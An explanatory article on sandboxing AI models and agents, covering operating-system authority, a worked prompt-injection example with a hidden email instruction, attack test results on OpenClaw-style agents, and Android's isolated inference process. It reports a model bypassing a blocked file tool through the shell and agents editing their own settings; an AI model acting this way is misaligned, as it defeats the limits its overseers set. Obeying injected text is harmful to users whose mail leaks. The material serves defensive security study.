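# Isolating AI models inside an operating system behind a service API and a process boundary

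## How an operating system grants authority, and where a model fits in

Phones and personal computers now ship with language models as part of the operating system. An application can send such a model text and get back a summary, a translation or a suggested reply, much as it would use the system's printing service. A *model service* is the component that loads and runs the model and answers these requests. Its API (application programming interface) is the set of requests it accepts. Some of these models also drive *agents*, programs that run a model in a loop and carry out the actions specified in its output, such as opening a file or sending a message.

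One way to limit the harm a model can do is to run it in a separate process with few or no rights, and to let other programs communicate with it only through messages. The model's output then has no effect until another component reads it, checks it and acts on it. The protection depends on what the model's process can do and on what other programs do in response to its output. The second is easy to overlook and accounts for most of the difficulty. Both depend on *system authority*, the rights to read, change or send things on a device, which operating systems could grant and withhold long before they ran language models.

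### The kernel, processes and permissions

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) builds this idea from two pieces of hardware. A register marks out the memory the running program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. A single bit records whether the running program may change that register. Only the supervisor, which today would be the kernel, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at an entry point fixed in advance.

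Modern processors use more elaborate memory tables, but the basic arrangement is the same. A *process* is a running program with its own memory and its own set of rights, and the kernel keeps it separate from every other process. To open a file, use the network or start another program, a process has to make a system call, that same controlled jump into the kernel, and the kernel allows or refuses it. A process can still compute even if the kernel refuses all its requests. This makes it practical to isolate a model, because inference needs the model's weights, a lot of memory and time on a processor or graphics chip, but hardly any of the rights that a mail program needs.

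On Unix and its descendants, the kernel grants authority mainly by user account. Each process has a numeric user ID, which the kernel compares with the owner and permissions of any file the process tries to open. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, call the scheme very coarse because it mainly distinguishes the superuser, who may do nearly anything, from everyone else. Accounts protect users from one another but do little to protect a user from her own programs, because a program she starts normally runs with all of her rights. A game, for example, can read the same documents as her tax software.

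With phones, operating systems began granting rights to apps as well as to people. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that on Android and iOS, an app declares the permissions it needs in advance, and the user must grant them before the app can reach certain features or data. Isolating a model goes a step further by giving one component fewer rights than the program it serves. Android already offers a form of this in its isolated process, which the kernel strips of nearly all rights.

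### What the kernel can guarantee about a message

A process without rights is useful only if something can communicate with it. *Inter-process communication* (IPC) means messages that one process sends another through a channel the operating system controls. Because the kernel sets up the channel, it can identify who is at the other end. In Saltzer and Schroeder's simple machine, the supervisor keeps a table that the programs cannot access, with one entry per program. The entry in use identifies the program accountable for what the processor is doing. Modern kernels use process and user IDs for the same purpose. A receiving program can therefore get the sender's identity from the kernel and ignore any name the sender gives in the message.

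The kernel can establish that a request to send an email came from the mail app, but not that the user wanted the email sent. It also identifies only the last sender. If the mail app copies a request from a web page or a model's answer and passes it on, the request arrives under the mail app's name. A *mediator* is the component that receives a request, establishes who sent it and decides whether it goes ahead. It can rely on the kernel for the sender's name, but has to judge everything else itself.

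A *typed interface* accepts only messages of declared forms, such as a number or a string of bounded length, and rejects anything else before acting on it. Messages can also carry access to a resource. On Unix, a process refers to a file it has opened by a small number, the file descriptor, and can send that descriptor to another process. The kernel then creates a matching entry for the receiver, which can use the file even though it could never have opened it. A descriptor is a common form of *capability*, an unforgeable handle that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. A more privileged program can open the file containing a model's weights and pass the descriptor to a model process that has no access to the file system.

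### Reference monitors, least privilege and confinement

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, worked on a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel assumed instead a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could run programs of his own. Its proposal was the *reference monitor*, a mediator that checks every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what the user may do. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

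- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of GCOS ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

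Because every access must be checked, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard as the reference monitor. A language model cannot meet that standard, because nobody can test its behaviour completely and the text it reads can change what it does. A model that screens other models' actions may be a useful filter, but it is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

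Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. *Least privilege* is the best known: every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. It presupposes a "foolproof method" of identifying the source of each request, and it calls for scepticism towards any shortcut that remembers an earlier decision. (An "always allow" button is such a shortcut.)

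*Least common mechanism*, a less famous item on their list, applies directly to model services. Any mechanism that several users share could carry information between them, so designers should keep such mechanisms few. A single process that runs the model for every app on a phone is one such mechanism. Giving each app its own copy of the model would avoid the problem but require holding several copies of a very large file in memory.

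In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how one program, the customer, can give data to another program it does not trust, the service, and make sure the service passes the data to nobody else. He assumed that the system already blocks all unauthorised access and found two remaining dangers. The service may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's data.

Lampson lists several ways a service can leak a customer's data. Most obviously, it can remember the data until the service's owner calls it, write the data to a file, or send it to the owner's process by IPC. Less obviously, it can encode data in the bill it issues, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the signal from the system's performance. Lampson called this last kind a *covert channel*, meaning a channel not intended to carry information. Total isolation, in which the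 confined program calls no other program and keeps nothing between calls, would be sufficient, but he judged it impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor. He settled for a supervisor that the customer trusts, with controls on the remaining channels or at least a limit on how much they can carry.

Denying an inference process access to files and the network closes the obvious leaks. But if the process serves several apps and retains anything between requests, it can still leak one app's data to another through its memory, which is the first channel on Lampson's list.

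Lampson saw no general technical remedy for a service that does its job wrongly, short of certifying the program, but he noted that wrong output at least leaves the customer with evidence. That helps little with language models. Isolation doesn't stop a misleading summary, because the summary travels through the legitimate channel, and the evidence is useful only if somebody checks the output before a program acts on it.

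### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, *Operating Systems Review*, October 1988) describes a program that acted on a request it should have refused. The incident took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler permission to write to its home directory, SYSX, so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

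Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the operators granted the licence. Hardy rejected the obvious repairs because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some of them might have legitimate access to SYSX itself, and a special check for the billing file would miss other sensitive files in the same directory.

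Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's rights, with no way to indicate which one to use for a given file. A *confused deputy* is a program that has rights of its own and is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was capabilities. The user passes the compiler a handle to the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no handle to it. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show how to apply this remedy with ordinary Unix tools, using a launcher with limited rights that opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler.

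### OpenSSH as a precedent

The closest precedent for putting a model in a process without rights is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server ran as superuser because it had to read the machine's private key, check passwords and create terminals. It also had to interpret data from anyone who connected, so one mistake in the code that handled this data could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

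Provos and colleagues split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic. Before login, it runs under an otherwise unused user ID and can access only an empty directory. A privileged parent, the monitor, performs the few operations that need special rights, and the child has to request each one over a socket.

Most of the security depends on limiting what the child can request over that socket. Each request starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit number for its type, and the monitor keeps a table of the types valid at each stage of the login. Two types are valid at first. After the cryptographic key exchange, the only valid request is to look up a user, and requests to check a password or a key become valid only after that lookup. If the child sends anything out of turn, the monitor shuts down. The child never receives the private key; it can only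 request a signature made with it. When a logged-in user needs a terminal, the monitor creates one and passes back a file descriptor.

The split moved about two thirds of the code, including libraries, into the process without special privileges. It changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added roughly 3,000 new ones. It made no noticeable difference to speed. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds, compared with 0.775 before. Provos and colleagues then reviewed known security holes, including an integer overflow in a function that processed network packets and a bug in zlib, a third-party compression library, that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. These bugs still existed in the divided server, but they no longer gave an attacker superuser rights. The estimate that two thirds of future bugs would be similarly contained is weaker evidence because it assumes that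 bugs are spread evenly through the code, and Provos and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A later OpenSSH README describes the separation as mandatory.

Two limits of the design also apply to models. First, an attacker who controls the child can still send requests to the monitor, so the interface becomes the next target. Second, the child has all the rights of the logged-in user after login, so an attacker who exploits a bug at that stage can do anything that user could, though they no longer gain control of the whole machine. An agent that acts with its owner's rights carries the same risk, and the owner's mail and photographs are most of what needs protecting on a phone.

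The analogy also fails in one respect, because the OpenSSH monitor mostly decides questions with definite answers, such as whether a password matches. There is no comparable test for whether a summary is faithful or whether the user would have wanted a particular reply sent.

### Three threats

The threat most like the one OpenSSH faces is a bug in the inference code. An inference engine is ordinary software that reads model files, decodes text and images, and manages large blocks of memory, often in languages such as C++ that do not prevent memory errors. A malformed image could in principle trigger such an error and give an attacker control of the process, just as a malformed packet could in the SSH server. The attacker would then have the rights of that process, and would gain little directly if it had none.

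Anyone who can get text in front of a model, in a web page or an email for example, can attempt *indirect prompt injection* by including instructions in that text. The model may follow them because it receives the user's request and the material it is to work on as one sequence of text, and it does not reliably separate instructions from content. If it does follow them, the output serves the attacker even though the code runs as its programmers intended, with no memory error or failed access check.

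Pirch and colleagues consider it infeasible, for the foreseeable future, to make models resist this kind of manipulation. They therefore treat the model as completely untrusted, just as an operating system has to stay secure even when phishing has deceived a user. In *AgenticOS*, a proposal for an operating system built around agents, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also list a fully compromised agent process and poisoned tool output as separate threats. They add that a sandbox alone is not enough, because an agent with permission to read an internal data source, summarise it and write a report can leak secrets through a chain of permitted steps.

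The remaining threat is that the model itself, without any attacker, may try to do something its user does not want, because it has misread the task or because training has left it with aims that differ from the user's. People disagree about how often training has this effect, particularly in small models that run on a phone, but designers can build a boundary without settling that question. Zhao and colleagues do not assume that the agent is trustworthy. Unlike prompt injection, this threat involves no hostile text, so screening the input for such text does not help.

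### Effective authority, and an email that forwards the mail

The following formula is a bookkeeping aid for comparing designs. It is not a result from the literature.

**effective authority = the rights of the inference process + every action other programs will take because of its output**

The plus sign joins two sets of possible actions. An action belongs to the second set if any output, however unlikely, would lead some program to carry it out. Unlikely outputs count because an attacker may choose the text the model reads. Isolation shrinks the first set, sometimes almost to nothing, but does not change the second. Only mediation, a check between the output and the action, limits the second set. In agents without such a boundary, including many of the OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the model, its tools and file access share one zone of trust, so the two sets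 are not distinct. The formula does not cover covert channels because it includes only actions, not leaks.

Suppose a phone runs its model in a process with no access to files, the network or accounts. The user opens an email from a stranger and taps "Summarise". The mail app sends the email's text to the model service, the service uses the kernel to identify the caller as the mail app, and the inference process computes an answer. But the email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest message from the user's bank and forward it to an outside address.

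The consequences depend on what the mail app does with the answer. If the app only displays it as plain text, the worst possible output is a false statement. That can do harm, for instance by giving a fraudster's telephone number as the bank's, but nothing leaves the phone unless the user acts on it. Suppose instead that, to make the assistant more helpful, the developers have the app also check the answer for *tool calls*, structured output that specifies a function for a program to run and the arguments to use. The model follows the hidden line and produces a call to the forwarding function, with the attacker's address as an argument. The mail app, which has the right to read the mailbox and send mail, then finds the bank's message and forwards it to the attacker.

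The kernel correctly allowed every operation, because the program that read the mailbox and the program that used the network each had permission. The inference process still has no rights. The mail app has acted like Hardy's compiler by applying the user's authority to a destination supplied by someone with no authority over the mailbox. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software-security company Semgrep, makes the same comparison for AI agents in general and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

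The mail app could prevent this in several ways. It could treat "Summarise" as a request that returns a string of limited length and never search that string for actions, so the model's output could not trigger forwarding. For a "Reply" button, the app can fix the recipient before the model runs and let the model write only the body, so that no output can redirect the message. But the recipient is then the stranger who wrote the hidden line. If the model could also read the rest of the mailbox, the reply could contain the bank's message, so the app has to limit what the model reads for the task as well as what its output can trigger. The app could also show the user the draft and wait for approval. This works as long as people read what they approve, but Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, which is already familiar from phone permissions.

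The other two threats expose the email app at the same point. An attacker who exploits a bug in the inference code controls a process without rights, but can write its output directly instead of having to manipulate the model. The attacker may also read other data in that process's memory, including another app's request if the process serves several. A model that decides on its own to forward the email produces the same tool call without an attacker. In all these cases, the email app receives a correctly identified request from the model service to send an email, and cannot tell from the request which case it is. The app can still check the address, the contents and what the user had asked for.

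## OpenClaw-style agents: what happens without a boundary

In the email example, the developers gave the model's output access to a function it didn't need, one that forwards mail. OpenClaw gives it a command shell. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It works with local files, email, calendars and web accounts. It came out in November 2025, and by May 2026 its GitHub repository had over 360,000 stars, the sixth-highest total on the site. Pirch and colleagues use the term "OpenClaw-style" for agents that are open, easy to extend, and run in an environment the user controls.

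These agents are popular because of this breadth. Someone who wants a new ability can install a *skill*, a package of instructions that anyone may publish, and marketplaces offer over a million of them. The agent can also install skills itself or change its own code. Nobody has to wait for an operating-system vendor to define an interface first. Security restrictions tend to remove some of this flexibility, so developers have been slow to add them.

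### From a message to an action

Pirch and colleagues set out the loop that these agents share, using a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet:

1. The *runtime*, the ordinary program around the model, waits for an event such as a chat message or a timer. A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent.
2. The runtime gathers context: the conversation so far, stored notes (the user's location, for instance) and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It puts this material and the request into one list of messages.
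3. The runtime sends the list to the model and appends the model's output to it.
4. If the output is a tool call, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments and runs the tool, in this case one that fetches the forecast.
5. The runtime appends the tool's result to the list and returns to step 3. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its limit on steps, and the user then gets a reply.

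The model's output is a string in memory until step 4, when the runtime runs the tool. The tool runs with the rights of the account that started the agent, normally the user's own. Because one of the tools is a shell, the second term in the formula for effective authority (every action other programs will take because of the output) covers nearly everything the user could do at the keyboard.

Step 5 lets untrusted text influence the model's next decision. When the model chooses its next tool, the list contains both the user's request and any web page the agent fetched in an earlier round. These agents also condense long conversations into memory files, so a hostile line from that page can influence later sessions.

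### Where the comparison with an operating system breaks

Pirch and colleagues map the agent onto an operating system. The model corresponds to the untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, tools to system calls, and skills to programs. The model's context corresponds to memory, the agent's files to disk storage, the gateway to the network interface, and timers to the scheduler. The mapping is most useful where it fails, because each failure shows a protection that the agent lacks.

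Memory is the clearest case. Programs in a shell script exchange data only through pipes or files, but an agent's tools all add their results to the same context, and the model uses all of it for the next call. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt to isolate one tool's data from another's in any of the four agents they studied.

A skill is only loosely like a program. A skill describes in ordinary language how to reach a goal, sometimes with programs attached, and the model decides at run time which tools to call, whereas a processor executes a program's instructions as written. The same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context, so users cannot tell what the agent will do with a skill by reading it before they install it.

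Ordinary programs cannot change the kernel's list of system calls, but a skill can add its own tools or replace a trusted one. The runtime then runs the replacement under the trusted tool's name, with the user's rights.

### Two faults in all four agents

All four agents put trusted and untrusted data into one context, and nothing in the resulting tool call shows which part prompted it. In the email example, the app could fix the recipient of a reply before the model ran. In a general-purpose agent, the model chooses the tool, the recipient and the text, so the app can't fix any of them in advance.

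The other fault is that, unlike in OpenSSH, the code deciding whether a file is off limits runs with the same rights as the code that handles incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message-handling code, or gets the agent to edit its own settings, can bypass the file check. Pirch and colleagues report this for all four agents, but the claim fits NemoClaw less well, because an outer container also restricts which files that agent can reach.

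### What the tests found

OpenClaw is designed mainly for features. IronClaw is a security-minded rewrite in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Nanobot's core loop is kept under 6,000 lines of Python so that people can review it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container, which limits the files and network addresses OpenClaw can reach.

Pirch and colleagues assumed an attacker who can message the agent or supply a skill, file or website that it will use. The attacker knows the source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine. Each of the 16 attacks started from a clean virtual machine. Monitoring code in the Linux kernel recorded whether the forbidden event occurred, so the result did not depend on what the agent reported. The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.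 The agent used Qwen3.5-122B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded. "n/a" marks attacks that did not apply to an agent, usually because the agent lacked the feature they targeted.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 (1 n/a) | 2 | 2 |
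| Separation between users and between skills (5) | 5 | 3 (2 n/a) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing of the host and the agent's own files (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web requests (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs and audits (2) | 2 | 1 (1 n/a) | 0 (1 n/a) | 2 |
| **Total (16)** | **16** | **7 (4 n/a)** | **7 (1 n/a)** | **11** |

The best results were in the sandboxing group, where Nanobot stopped all five attacks and IronClaw and NemoClaw stopped four each. But Nanobot's sandbox is off by default. The researchers turned it on because the project's documentation recommends it, so people who keep the default setting are less protected than the table suggests.

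NemoClaw's container stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's code and to collect credentials from the host. All five attacks between users or between skills still succeeded, because the users and skills share the same space inside the container.

Two attacks worked on every agent: extracting another user's data, and getting the agent to message a third party who had never contacted it. OpenClaw failed every test even though the project had published a formal threat model and written some policy checks. Pirch and colleagues attribute this partly to immature code. For example, OpenClaw's audit component searched for a dangerous function call but recognised only one way of writing it.

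### One trusted person per agent

OpenClaw's founder addresses part of this in the blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* (2026), explaining that each agent is meant for one trusted person. Sharing an agent also shares its tools, by design, and groups should give each trust boundary its own agent and credentials.

This is a fair objection to the tests of separation between users, and it may also apply to other attacks, since 11 of the 16 came from someone messaging the agent. It does not apply to the five attacks that came through skills, all of which worked on OpenClaw. It also does not address the risk to a sole owner who asks the agent to read a stranger's email, because the stranger's text then enters the same context as her own.

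OpenClaw has also been moving away from the assumption that each agent has one user. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register, describes new shared sessions in which several people use one agent. The same release added a sandbox for untrusted code, which is off by default, and a local store for secrets, which does not encrypt them on disk.

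### OpenClaw's vulnerability record

Pirch and colleagues cite over 100 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, for OpenClaw as of late April 2026. Five were critical and 41 high-severity. The third-party tracker vuln.today lists 551.

Many of the additional CVEs may cover faults that OpenClaw had already disclosed in the 535 security advisories it had published on GitHub by 30 April, so the difference need not mean that people later found hundreds of new ones. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published advisories by 15 May. Users may not hear of a fault even after it is published. Socket, a software-security company, points out that GitHub's automatic alerts cover only advisories that GitHub has reviewed, and cites research that puts the reviewed share at about 8% of the whole database.

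*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the system they affect. About two thirds affect three parts: the gateway (121), the code that receives input from chat channels (119), and the component that decides which commands may run (77). Only two concern the connection to the model's provider. Most of the faults are ordinary errors in the code meant to mediate requests, often in checks that examine the wording of a request but not what it refers to. In one case that vuln.today lists, the check on permitted commands examined the outer program but not the command that program would then run.

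OpenClaw disputes what such counts mean. According to its post, it received 1,309 submissions between 10 January and 30 April, and the maintainers closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 submitted as critical. Some of the rejected reports described only the agent running commands or plugins executing code. The maintainers are judging their own product, but the disagreement also comes from the design. Where a design has few internal boundaries, behaviour that would count as a breach in another system is how the product normally works, so no advisory will record it.

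According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical, and OpenClaw has fixed those that needed action. In several, permissions failed to carry over from one step of a request to the next, or a check approved one resource and the program later acted on another. Long-running tasks also needed to recheck permissions, so that an agent would lose access as soon as someone revoked it.

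### Coding agents have a similar gap

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which write and run software for developers, because the agents' makers control the environment more tightly. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers mainly coding agents, and compares Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT on 13 capabilities typical of an operating system, such as starting processes, keeping memory between sessions and loading extensions. OpenHands has all 13 in full. AutoGPT, the least like a coding tool of the five, has seven in full and the other six in part.

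Protections are much scarcer. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in agents. They judged that 11 carried over intact and 65 had no counterpart. Another 26 had a counterpart, but its protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route could bypass. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the usual security reasoning no longer applied. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and analysis, but they tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and the results overturned two verdicts.

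The paper's title overstates the case a little. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which the kernel runs. An agent with its user's rights does not run in that mode, since the kernel still blocks it from anything the user is not allowed to do. Codex CLI also runs in a kernel-enforced sandbox by default, and Claude Code asks for approval. The title describes the inside of an agent more accurately, where user requests, tool results and skills all lead to actions with the same authority.

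The experiment with Gemini CLI shows why it matters where a check is placed. Its file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approval. But in all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Nobody was attacking the system. The model finished its task with a tool that the restriction didn't cover. A kernel limit on the whole process would have applied to both tools.

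Other tests found that, in the same permissive mode, all three programs could edit their own settings files. In every run, a program resuming a saved session loaded a forged transcript entry as if the user had written it. Planting such an entry requires write access to the user's files, which the agent itself often has.

### Why written instructions are not enforcement

When an owner sets up an OpenClaw-style agent, the runtime writes text files that describe its identity, tools and expected behaviour, usually with security rules such as a warning about prompt injection. The model receives these rules as part of its context. Li and colleagues compared the rules with Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor and found that they meet none of them. The model may not follow a rule, so the check is not always invoked. Hostile text in the same input can override a rule, so the rules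 are not tamper-proof. Verifying a rule is also no easier than verifying the model that interprets it.

Instructions and training change models' behaviour, sometimes a great deal. When Pirch and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without adaptation. They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That fits the results for IronClaw, where six of the seven successful attacks still worked, but is hard to reconcile with the drop for OpenClaw. Li and colleagues found that most of the tools they tested had no safeguard against overwriting a file that someone else had just changed, yet the models preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file first.

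Such habits reduce accidents, but an attacker can look for wording that defeats them, and Pirch and colleagues made no sustained effort to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.5. In one IronClaw test, GPT-5.5 blacked out parts of another user's secret before returning it, but the runtime had already let the model read the secret.

Using a second model to approve an agent's actions adds less protection than it might seem to, because hostile content can reach that model through the agent. Li and colleagues tested the approval models in Claude Code and Codex CLI with broken or missing replies, and both failed safely by blocking the action every time. But both also read text written by the agent under review. Li and colleagues did not try to deceive the reviewers, so we can't estimate from their results how often that would work.

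### What known techniques can repair

Pirch and colleagues think that developers can fix many of these weaknesses without new research. Sandboxes and network filters transfer almost directly. IronClaw already runs many of its tools in a sandbox with a list of permitted web addresses, and NemoClaw filters network traffic for the whole agent. Just combining the protections now scattered across the four projects would be an improvement. Logs need storage that the agent can add to but not rewrite.

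Other techniques need adapting. A runtime could approximate the separation between processes by giving each tool call only the data it needs, running each skill in a fresh context and labelling text with its source. It could also apply least privilege to skills, so that a weather skill cannot read email and a summarising skill cannot use the network. The runtime would have to enforce these limits at every call. Moving features out of the core, as Nanobot does and as OpenClaw has begun to do, helps only if the separated parts also lose permissions.

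OpenClaw's post describes some progress of this kind. The project has begun replacing credentials in prompts and logs with references, and it has tightened its lists of permitted actions. The project also admits that the changes took features away from ordinary users, mostly to stop attacks that people with a single-user setup would never face.

None of these fixes makes the model itself trustworthy, so Pirch and colleagues also want policy checks outside it. Several research systems now build such checks beneath the agent. Even there, permissions solve only part of the problem. They can keep a weather skill out of the mailbox, which it never needs, but an assistant that answers email has to read strangers' messages and send its own in the same task.

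## Android's isolated inference process

Android's OnDeviceIntelligence framework runs a language model in a process that cannot open network connections or arbitrary files, whereas OpenClaw's runtime puts the model's output one step away from a shell. The Android framework's API has no call for sending a message or deleting a photo; Android has a separate framework, AppFunctions, for actions. An app sends a request and gets data back, and what happens next depends on the app.

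*AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of an online book about the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), describes the framework in detail. It concludes that an attacker who takes over the inference engine cannot get data off the device. Android's source code supports most of the description but not that conclusion.

### One request, from the app to the streamed reply

Suppose again that a mail app asks for a summary of an email. It has to be an app that the phone's maker supplied or approved, because OnDeviceIntelligence is a system API, which Android closes to ordinary apps from a store. The request goes through these steps:

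1. The app calls OnDeviceIntelligenceManager, a library class that runs inside the app's own process. It supplies the email's text, the feature it wants and a callback, an object through which it will receive the reply. The text travels in a *Bundle*, Android's general-purpose container of named values.
2. The library sends this as a message through *Binder*, Android's IPC mechanism. Binder runs in the kernel and attaches the sender's user ID to the message. Android normally gives each app a user ID of its own, so the ID identifies the app.
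3. The message arrives at system_server, the privileged process that hosts most of Android's core services. It inspects the Bundle, then checks that the app holds the permission USE_ON_DEVICE_INTELLIGENCE.
4. If the app has the permission, system_server starts the inference process (unless it is already running) and forwards the request with the app's user ID. It does not wait for the answer.
5. The inference process runs the model. It calls the callback for each piece of text as the model generates it, and once more with the final result.

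In this design, system_server is the mediator. It controls whether an app may use the model but does not interpret the text.

The inspection in step 3 comes from a 2024 change to Android's source. OmniROM, an independent Android project, keeps a public copy titled *Add bundle validations on request/response and state params*. The change is meant to make everything that enters the inference process effectively read-only. A Bundle can normally carry live Binder objects, each of which is a capability because its recipient can call the program behind it. The new code rejects any Bundle that contains one. It also accepts file descriptors only if they are read-only, rejects images that the receiver could modify, and turns off writing on shared memory. Without these rules, an app could inadvertently give the engine a way to reach the rest of the system along with the email.

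This is still looser than a typed interface. The rules restrict the kinds of value in a Bundle but not their names or the length of a string, and they apply equally to a summary and a tool call. Google gives ordinary apps a narrower interface through its ML Kit library, where each new piece of output arrives as a plain string, as Google's *StreamingCallback* page documents. This keeps file descriptors out of the output, though a string can still contain a false statement or a tool call.

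The 2024 code also leaves streamed replies unchecked. For an ordinary reply, system_server wraps the app's callback and checks the reply before passing it on. The same change defines a wrapper for streamed replies, but the function that handles streaming requests never uses it. That function gives the inference process the app's own callback, so the output goes directly to the app. The AOSP chapter covers a later version, and its diagrams show streamed replies passing through system_server. This is consistent with a later fix, but the diagrams are too simplified to confirm one.

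### Two services, one with storage and one without

A process that cannot read the disk cannot load a model's weights, which may take up gigabytes. Android therefore splits the model service into two parts, both supplied by the phone's maker. OnDeviceIntelligenceService runs in a normal process with access to storage, manages downloads and keeps the list of available features. OnDeviceSandboxedInferenceService runs the model in an isolated process.

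The weights reach the inference process as file descriptors, much as a terminal does in OpenSSH. The inference process requests a file by name, or all the files that belong to a feature, from system_server. system_server passes the request to the storage service, which opens the file and returns a descriptor. system_server then checks the descriptor's access mode with the kernel and hands it over only if it doesn't allow writing. The engine can read the weights but not alter the stored copy, so an attacker who takes over the engine cannot use this route to plant a modified model for later runs.

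Data other than descriptors also crosses the process boundary. e Foundation, which develops another Android-based system, has a copy of a later change that lets the inference process fetch a Bundle of metadata about a feature. The storage service can also send configuration updates to the engine, which returns a status message.

These channels carry data in both directions. The inference process chooses the file names it requests, and the storage service receives them. A compromised engine could encode a line of someone's email in those names or put it in a status message. The text would go no further unless the storage service logged such strings or passed them on. The file names also raise Hardy's problem, because the storage service uses its own rights to open files for a process that has none. It has to make sure that the engine can open only model files, whatever name it tries.

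Google's Sandeep Bandaru wrote an early version of the framework and, in *Adding system service for OnDeviceIntelligenceManager to manage remote service implementations*, called its isolated half OnDeviceTrustedInferenceService. The later name replaces "Trusted" with "Sandboxed", which better describes a component cut off from everything else in case it misbehaves.

### What the isolatedProcess flag removes

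The phone's maker isolates the inference service by setting android:isolatedProcess to "true" in the manifest, the file that lists a package's components and permissions. According to the AOSP chapter, the process then has no network access and cannot read the app's data directory. It also cannot query content providers, the components through which apps share data such as contacts. The system can limit the process's memory and kill it at any time.

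Google describes isolated processes similarly in its *On-Device Personalization developer guide*, which covers a different framework that runs third-party developers' code in an isolated process. According to the guide, such a process has no direct access to the network, local disks or other services. Google's paper *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) adds that isolated processes can keep data separate from the application that shipped the code. A package can therefore contain code that runs without the package's rights. Android does this mainly by giving the process a temporary user ID that owns no files and holds no permissions.

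Android seems to enforce the flag as well as recommend it. In OmniROM's copy of the source, the function that validates the configured services has an option named checkIsolated, which suggests that system_server rejects an inference service whose manifest lacks the flag.

The word "direct" in Google's guide matters because an isolated process keeps its Binder connections and can still use them to request actions from other programs. If the engine uses a graphics chip, it shares that chip with other programs, and data can leak between them through the chip without any message passing through the kernel.

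### Private Compute Core and AICore

Apps use Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, through AICore, a system service that Google's *About Android AICore* lists for phones with Android 14 and later. Google explains AICore's isolation in terms of the Private Compute Core, a scheme introduced in Android 12.

The Private Compute Core is for features that need very private data. Live Caption transcribes whatever is playing, Now Playing recognises music in the room, and Smart Reply suggests answers based on the conversation on the screen. On Pixel phones, a package called Android System Intelligence provides these features. It requests more than 50 permissions, including access to the camera, microphone, text messages, call log and background location. *Private Compute Core Architecture* describes granting such data permissions as generally safe, because the system limits where the data can go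 afterwards. Unlike an isolated process, which starts with almost no access, a package in the Private Compute Core can read a lot of data but has few ways to pass it on.

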